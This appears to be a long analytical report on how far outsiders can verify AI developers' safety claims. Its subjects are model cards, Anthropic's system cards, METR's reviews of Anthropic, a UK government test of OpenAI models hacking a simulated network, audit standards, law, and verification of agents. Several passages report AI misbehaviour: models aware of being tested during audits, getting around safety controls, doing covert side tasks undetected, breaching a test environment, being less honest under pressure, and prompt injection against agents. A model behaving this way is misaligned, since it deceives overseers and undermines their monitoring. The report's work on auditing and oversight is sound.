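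A keyword search can't distinguish developers who tested for a danger from those who only mentioned it. When Chae and colleagues looked at the content, they found that developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing a test, the failures they had seen or the conditions under which the safeguards broke down. That warning is true of almost any model, so readers learn almost nothing from it about the model being described.

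The number of keywords depended mainly on the company that made the model. Meta and Google used many, and Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so popular models were no more likely to have thorough cards. Liang and colleagues had found some sign that detailed cards increase downloads, which tended to rise when they wrote such cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation. The two results are compatible, because nearly all of the 500 models already had a card of some kind. But if a fuller description attracts users by itself, a developer can gain from writing one without doing any more testing.

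Chae and colleagues also note that developers often train a new model on an older model's outputs or feedback, but seldom disclose this in a standard way. This makes it easy for developers to borrow the older model's reputation. Users can't tell whether the new model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from the older one. Even when they know which older model was used, its test results cover a different set of weights.

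The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies instead of individual cards. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclosed particular facts about their data, models and users. The average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Some of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies rather than greater secrecy.

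*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares developers' reporting on their models with evaluations by outsiders. Its researchers rated 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 later evaluations from other sources, covering subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and interviewed developers. The developers' reporting was thin, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. But only developers could report authoritatively on the origin of their training data, the people who moderated it, and the cost of training.

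All these studies measure disclosure. A company can earn a high transparency score by openly describing a dangerous model, and one that invents its test results could score just as well until the fabrication is discovered. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, states explicitly that it did not set out to evaluate the models. It compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google to see how open and verifiable they were. To learn whether the figures are right, someone would have to measure again, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

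### Equal scores and different answers

A reader can sometimes show, without repeating the test, that the reported evidence is too weak for the claim. Developers often compress a language model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then announce "negligible degradation" because its average score has barely changed. Singh (2026) asked in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* whether readers could check such announcements.

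Gains and losses on individual questions cancel in a model's overall score. Singh compressed one model in two ways and gave both versions the same 1,000 mathematics problems, averaging over five repetitions. The versions scored 74.3% and 73.7%, but their results differed on nearly 18% of the problems, with only the first version right on 9.1% and only the second right on 8.5%. This was the most extreme of Singh's eight comparisons, but the pattern is common. Among 1,707 comparisons drawn from published results, 145 showed exactly the same score before and after compression, and in 128 of those the model had changed which questions it got right.

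To call two models equivalent, a developer first has to say how big a difference would matter. If *m* is that margin and *d* is the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, the number of questions needed is about

[(1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* / *m*]².

The first number limits the risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent to 5%. The second gives an 80% chance of recognising two models that really are equally accurate. With a margin of two percentage points, Singh's example requires 2,730 questions, nearly three times the 1,000 in the test. A margin of one point would require about 10,900. The formula takes into account how often the models disagree, but not how hard the questions are.

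Singh then collected 17 published claims of equivalence from research papers on compression methods, official model cards and the documentation of companies whose software runs the models. Singh excluded one under rules fixed in advance. None of the other 16 had a margin declared beforehand, and none came with the individual answers for the tasks it relied on, though three sources had released answers for other tasks. Five gave too little information to assess the claim numerically.

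Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and most compressed models may be good enough for their users. The sample is also small. Even if one claim in six in the wider literature stated a margin, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. But anyone can verify the finding about these 16 by opening the documents and looking for a margin.

### Six claims from Anthropic's system cards

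The same questions apply to individual statements in a system card. The first three claims below come from Anthropic's November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the other three come from the September card for version 5.1.

| Claim | Who states it | Who ran the test or saw the event | Version | What is public | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Teams using the model, and graders who scored their reports | Mythos 5.2 | Summary scores and findings | No report looked very feasible, and Anthropic judged what that meant for the threshold |
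| Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks | METR, in text that Anthropic could edit | METR, which also used information from Anthropic | An early snapshot | METR's summary | An outsider with partial evidence held this view on 23 September |
| Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested in 43% of audit transcripts | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a model as judge | Mythos 5.2 | The percentage and the scoring rule | The audit may not show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing |
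| A test of Mythos 5.1's skill at influence campaigns was inconclusive | Anthropic | Anthropic | Helpful-only variant | The result and Anthropic's reasons for doubting it | The test neither establishes the danger nor rules it out |
| Mythos 5.1 got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs | Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring of its own use | Mythos 5.1 | An upper limit on the rate | Cases that the monitoring recognised were rare |
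| Mythos 5.1's breach of a test environment was of low severity | Anthropic | An outside partner saw it, and Anthropic rated it | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's description | The breach happened, and its severity is the developer's judgement |

The biology claim has the most human work behind it. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5.

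The feasibility scores are the better evidence because graders judged actual reports. The other figures are people's guesses about what would have happened without the model, and a comparison with teams who worked without it would be stronger evidence. The graders also found that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning if a later model suddenly overcame those weaknesses.

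The 43% figure affects how much a reader should trust the rest of the alignment results. Anthropic had an investigator examine each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored it. A score of 6 or more means the readings linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

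cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The direction is important. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit is too reassuring. If it treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game, it may behave worse in the audit than it would with a real user. An experimenter could find out by suppressing the suspicion, or making the scenarios more realistic, and comparing the results. cheema gives Anthropic credit for measuring the awareness at all and for admitting that it lowers confidence in the assessment.

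A low percentage can also represent many cases. If Anthropic had monitored 100 million outputs, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 10,000 cases. Monitoring can count only the cases it catches, so a model that hid such behaviour well would have a lower measured rate. Anthropic reports in the same card that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

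In the influence-campaign test, the variant without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern. Anthropic said it did not accept the result because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but they would have been just as fair if the model had scored below the range, so a reader should check whether a developer is equally strict with reassuring results.

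Anthropic writes that the 5.1 models set records on several third-party benchmarks. Other people designed those tests, but Anthropic may still have run them, chosen the settings and scored the answers.

### Reporting standards

A reader could fill in such a table much faster if developers always supplied the same details. In 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in documents such as system cards, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It first covered automated tests of models' knowledge and skill in chemistry and biology.

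Under STREAM, a developer should explain which danger a test is relevant to, how the questions were written and the answers graded, and exactly which version of the model was tested. The developer should also describe the tools and instructions the model had, because a model with a poor set-up can seem less able than it is. Results should come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison, such as the scores of human experts. The developer should then explain how the results led to its conclusion and what results would have overturned it.

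The last request would answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have crossed CB-2. It would also make later cards more informative, because once a developer has named the score that would change its mind, readers will notice if it moves the threshold after a later model reaches that score. Without a stated score, the developer can call each new result too low even as scores keep rising.

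Singh proposes a shorter standard for comparing two models. Developers should declare a margin, test for equivalence within it, report how many individual answers changed, compare the number of questions with the number required, and publish the answers. Singh shows that developers can often do all this with data they already have. In the example of the two compressed models, the full report used the same run as the ordinary one but showed that 1,000 questions were too few.

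Sidhpurwala and colleagues focus more on what happens after publication. They propose that each safety flaw in an AI system should have a public identifier, as security flaws in software already do, and that the system's card should list the flaws its developer has fixed. A customer could then look up a flaw instead of comparing two editions of a long document. The proposal depends on someone other than the developer confirming the fixes, since otherwise a flaw marked "fixed" is still only the developer's claim.

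A test can be fully reported and still be poor. A developer could supply every detail that STREAM requests about a test that is far too easy, although a reader could then see the problem. Anyone applying these standards also has to assume, as users of the risk-of-bias tool in medicine do, that the report describes something that happened.

### How far better rules can reduce self-reporting bias

Defenders of model cards can argue that self-reporting bias limits disclosure in general, since companies also prepare their own financial accounts and drug makers report their own trials. On this view, the bias is a reason to improve the rules for model cards rather than dismiss the cards.

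Anthropic reports in its September card that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A developer has little reason to invent such findings, so they deserve more weight than its praise for its own model. But they don't show how many other unwelcome findings it left out.

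Whether a rule helps depends on how the bias gets in. A fixed list of topics makes it harder for a developer to skip an awkward one unnoticed. Publishing a model's full responses deals with biased scoring. In a small side experiment, Singh changed only the program that extracted the final answer from one model's responses to a set of mathematics problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. Readers given only the score wouldn't know about this choice of program, but with the responses they could try both programs themselves.

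Neither rule helps if the developer repeats a test and publishes the best run. Suppose two models are equally accurate but disagree on 17.66% of questions, as Singh's two versions did. On a fresh set of 1,000 questions, their scores will typically differ by about 1.3 points in either direction. A developer who tries five such sets and reports the most favourable will, on average, show an advantage of about 1.5 points that doesn't exist. The published answers will be genuine, so rescoring them will give the same result.

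The remedy for that is to commit publicly, before testing, to reporting every run, much like registering a medical trial. Bramley and colleagues' worst cases include registered trials, which suggests that such a commitment would do little against invented results.

These rules can't make every disclosure checkable. A developer can't safely publish the most detailed plans from a weapons exercise, and outsiders can't work out from a finished model exactly what data went into it. A template can require the developer to answer, but unless somebody else has access to the plans or the records, readers still have to take the developer's word.

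## Outside reviews of AI developers and what the reviewers could see

A few outsiders get to see a developer's records, and some test its models themselves. "Outside review" can mean reading the developer's report, inspecting the data behind it, rerunning its tests or designing new ones. Each can catch mistakes that the others miss.

| What the outsider does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
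|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's report | Conclusions that don't follow from the reported evidence | Results that the developer misreported or left out |
| Inspects internal data | Differences between what the developer knows and what it published | Errors in the data, and records that the developer didn't supply |
| Reruns the developer's tests | Wrong scores, lucky runs and invented results | Dangers that the tests can't detect |
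| Runs tests of its own | Dangers that the developer overlooked | Anything outside the conditions of the new tests |

Reading an argument can be enough to show that it is weak, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. These objections didn't depend on finding a wrong figure. METR had also seen some of Anthropic's non-public evidence through other work, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

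Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the August risk report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

That is reassuring about this review but less reassuring about the arrangement. If evaluators wrote five favourable reviews and five critical ones, and developers vetoed four of the critical ones, readers would see six reviews, five of them favourable. All six could truthfully state that the developer had redacted nothing.

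### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the hours of about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

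*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list of what it received, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR was again relying on Anthropic's own measurements.

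METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team, but not all, held this view. The published figures vary a good deal.

| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
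| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The benchmark analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The analysis's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, which could change the result just as much. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

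In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the results, and the experiment may turn out to be useless.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up in progress. If progress had doubled, it would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much AI had contributed.

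Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the internal data changed their minds, which is some evidence that they were not just trying to confirm a view they already held.

### A factor of two

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

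The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubts. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a reader who took "not yet" as a firm finding would have been misled. Only someone who had read both versions could have discovered this, because neither the public report alone nor a rerun of Anthropic's tests would have revealed it.

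A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

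METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. The two organisations disagreed about how close those models were to the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

Around the time METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have influenced this decision,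 but the filing's wording doesn't show that it did.

It is unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A company about to sell shares may want investors to think it is moving fast, but crossing one of its own safety thresholds invites calls to slow down.

### Evidence that only METR could use

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

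METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe publicly, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

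METR could reach its own conclusions despite the redactions, but they stop anyone else from finding a mistake in its reasoning. This matters more because the hidden evidence was hard to interpret. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another competent evaluator might have reached a different estimate from the same documents. McCandlish's agreement doesn't remove this worry, since he and METR presumably looked at much of the same data.

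How much a reader has to take on trust depends on the claim. METR published an interval and the results of other analyses for the estimate of 1.9, so outsiders can argue about the method. METR also reported that it had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be the assessment's most important finding, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has little beyond METR's endorsement to support that finding.

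Readers must also trust that Anthropic gave METR accurate and representative data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing an unfavourable finding. But only Anthropic could look up its compute records, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the answer would have been embarrassing.

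Other METR reviews left less out. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged the redactions justified on balance. It also admitted that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The redaction statement therefore helps a reader judge how far to rely on METR's name.

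### Tests that the UK government ran itself

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of two OpenAI models by building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and having the models attack it. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which makes the other results more informative because it shows that being a capable model was not enough to succeed.

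Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out luck as the main explanation. A model that got in only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. But this calculation applies only to the test conditions, which were unusual in several ways.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get from the models. Nobody was defending the network, which made the attacks easier than attacks on a well-run company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model extra access from the start. The runs are therefore weaker evidence about an attacker who begins without that access.

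In many hacking exercises, the designers plant a route for the attacker to find. The institute made Zero Energy harder by planting none, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. The network also had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier simulation, which a model had first completed only in April.

OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute said its results supported that rating. In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, OpenAI reserved this rating for models that could, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The Zero Energy results fit that description fairly well, although a simulated network without defenders is an easier target than some real ones. OpenAI presumably supplied the versions without safeguards, but the institute's results are still stronger evidence than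 agreement based on OpenAI's own scores would be, because a mistake in OpenAI's tests could not have caused these successes.

A failure would have been weaker evidence about the rating. A model that breaks into a network shows that it can do so under those conditions, but when a model fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. An outside test can therefore confirm a high risk rating more easily than a low one, though readers need outside confirmation more when a developer calls its own model safe.

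In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this.

### Four levels of assurance

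Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit depends on the company's word.

| Level | What auditors do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly the properties of a particular system, and rely heavily on information from the company | The best of existing practice, recommended as a starting point for advanced AI in general |
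| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |
| AAL-4 | Go far enough to rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

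Suppose a developer claims to monitor all its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor on one system and accept the developer's description of where else it runs. At AAL-2, the auditor might read incident records, interview staff and look for agents that nobody monitors. At AAL-3, the auditor would want evidence that the records were complete. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to rule out that the developer was running hidden agents on computers it had not disclosed.

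METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, because METR saw a lot of internal data and interviewed staff. But it concentrated on one question, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. The AI Security Institute's test would rank low on this scale because it examined only particular models in one simulated network. Yet readers have to rely less on the developer's word for the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in than for METR's claim about bottlenecks. An assurance level describes a whole audit, so it can't replace a description of the evidence for each finding.

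The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published an account of third-party assessment in 2025. It presents such assessment as a tool that developers can use, where appropriate, to confirm or add to their own work. Brundage and colleagues would give developers less control. They want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and auditors who choose their own criteria instead of validating the company's preferred tests. Both groups have a stake in the matter, since the forum represents the companies being examined and several of the people behind the assurance levels work for organisations that do the examining.

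### Security, cost and the supply of auditors

Developers can reasonably worry that an auditor will leak their secrets or that somebody will steal them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Anthropic has adopted something like the first suggestion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR evaluators work in the company's offices on its equipment.

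These precautions limit what information leaves the company, but they also mean that readers see less. One remedy is to give the full report to people with authority over the company. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary and sending the unredacted version to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena METR's full report.

Cost seems a weaker objection. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, which costs very little compared with training an advanced model, and METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Repeating an assessment of that size every quarter, for each of six developers and each of the four kinds of risk, would occupy about 50 full-time evaluators. They would have to understand the models well enough to notice when a test was misleading,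 and many people with that knowledge already work for the developers.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, letting small organisations combine their expertise and creating a body to audit the auditors. They concede that auditing will be hard to expand quickly without lowering standards. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would help with the shortage, since a second team could rerun one without spending eleven weeks inside the company.

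Cotra (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be proved wrong. Companies don't yet make standard, testable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Even a well-staffed auditor with complete access would have to use its judgement, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop good safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Brundage and colleagues could reply that auditors can already check simpler matters, such as whether a company follows its own policies. That seems right, but passing such an audit would not show that the policies were adequate.

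### Reviewers who need the developer's permission

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

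METR reported another possible conflict of interest in its November assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's contribution. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's record is the best reply to Gyges. METR said publicly that the February risk report didn't support its own conclusion, and six months later it questioned Anthropic's position on the acceleration threshold. Readers have more reason to believe an evaluator's agreement if it sometimes disagrees in public. This record is evidence of METR's candour, but METR has less power than a bank supervisor. It has to ask for documents that a supervisor could demand, and Anthropic was able to drop the compute check.

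Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they examine and should not depend on it financially. METR declines payment and so avoids the main conflict that affected Gujarat's auditors. It still depends on Anthropic for access, and no fee arrangement can change that. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this dependence by having governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. Companies would then have a reason to admit auditors even when they expected criticism.

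Evaluators also depend on a company's employees. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it fired them over a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute that account. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

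Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break rules about what to share. Outsiders don't have the messages that would settle the dispute. Employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably say less, and evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both employees and the company's secrets.

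### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring outside tests. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose large-scale risks, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. They may skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

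California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires disclosure instead. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to reduce them. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by stating that it had used none, because legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill.

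SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of these reports.

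## Agent attestations and measurements of agents in use

METR's evaluators had eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, but an AI agent may have less than a second to decide whether to send money or private documents to an unfamiliar agent it meets online. Engineers have designed several kinds of machine-readable evidence to inform that decision. Most of this evidence is about who runs the unfamiliar agent, although what the agent will do matters more for that decision.

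### One agent meets another

Suppose a purchasing agent needs a contract translated and finds a translation agent that it has never dealt with. It first reads that agent's card, which lists the agent's skills and how to reach it under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google for messages between agents. The operator has written on the card that the agent translates 40 languages and deletes every document afterwards. Fetching the card from the operator's website over a secure connection shows that the site served the file, but the purchasing agent still has only the operator's word that these claims are true.

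The operator may also have signed the card with a secret key, but a signature doesn't make the contents true. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the standards for identifying agents and concluded that A2A's signatures protect only the card's integrity.

A signature is more useful if something connects the key to a known party. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft system that links an agent to a web domain. Another program can then confirm that the registration is current and that the agent it is talking to holds the right key. An impostor without the key would fail these checks. But if several agents share a key, it doesn't identify any one of them. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys.

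### Remote attestation

Remote attestation provides evidence about the software on the other agent's machine. As the machine starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of each program that loads. A verifier then sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The verifier compares the fingerprints with reference values, the fingerprints that the approved software would produce. The purchasing agent acts on the verifier's verdict, so it doesn't have to interpret the fingerprints itself.

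Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an agent's own signed record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and attestation to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The comparison works for custody but slightly overstates what attestation shows, because a flight recorder shows what the aircraft did, while attestation shows which software the machine had loaded.

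Sokolov tested the method on an emulated security chip, with a made-up fingerprint standing in for an AI model. The verifier accepted a fresh report from the approved configuration, detected a change in the model's fingerprint, and rejected an old report. It also rejected a forged record of an agent's action that was paired with a genuine report. These four cases show that the steps work together. They don't show how the method would perform on real hardware, as Sokolov acknowledges, or how often a determined attacker would succeed.

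Even a genuine match doesn't guarantee that the purchasing agent's contract will be handled properly. The approved software may translate badly. The contract may contain hidden instructions that make the translating agent forward it to a stranger, and the fingerprints would still match because the model would be the same. The chip also measures only what engineers chose to include, which in some deployments leaves out the model. Relying on the match also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

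| Step | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the card from a website | The site served this text | Whether the text is true |
| Verify the card's signature | A key's holder signed the text and nobody has altered it | Who holds the key, and whether the text is true |
| Ask the agent to prove it has the key | The agent can use the key | Whether other agents use it too |
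| Look the agent up in a registry | Somebody registered this identity | Whether a working agent exists |
| Request remote attestation | The measured software matched the reference values | How that software will handle this contract |

The purchasing agent could test the other agent's translations by sending a page for which it already has a good translation. It has no comparable way to test whether the other agent deletes documents.

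### Registered agents on three blockchains

An unfamiliar agent's past customers might know how it behaves. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It proposed three registries: one for identities, one for customers' feedback and one for independent checks of agents' work. The first draft left users to confirm that a registered web domain matched the one on the agent's card.

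For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
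| Reviews without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that declared a service. Xiong and colleagues call these services "live" in their abstract, but their classification required only that the file list a service, so the share of agents that would have answered a request may be lower. ASPERN, a company that tracks automated finance on blockchains, reports that 683 of the 2,579 agent hosts it contacted answered, or about 26%. This rate can't be applied to registered agents, because one host can serve many agents and some hosts may not come from these registries.

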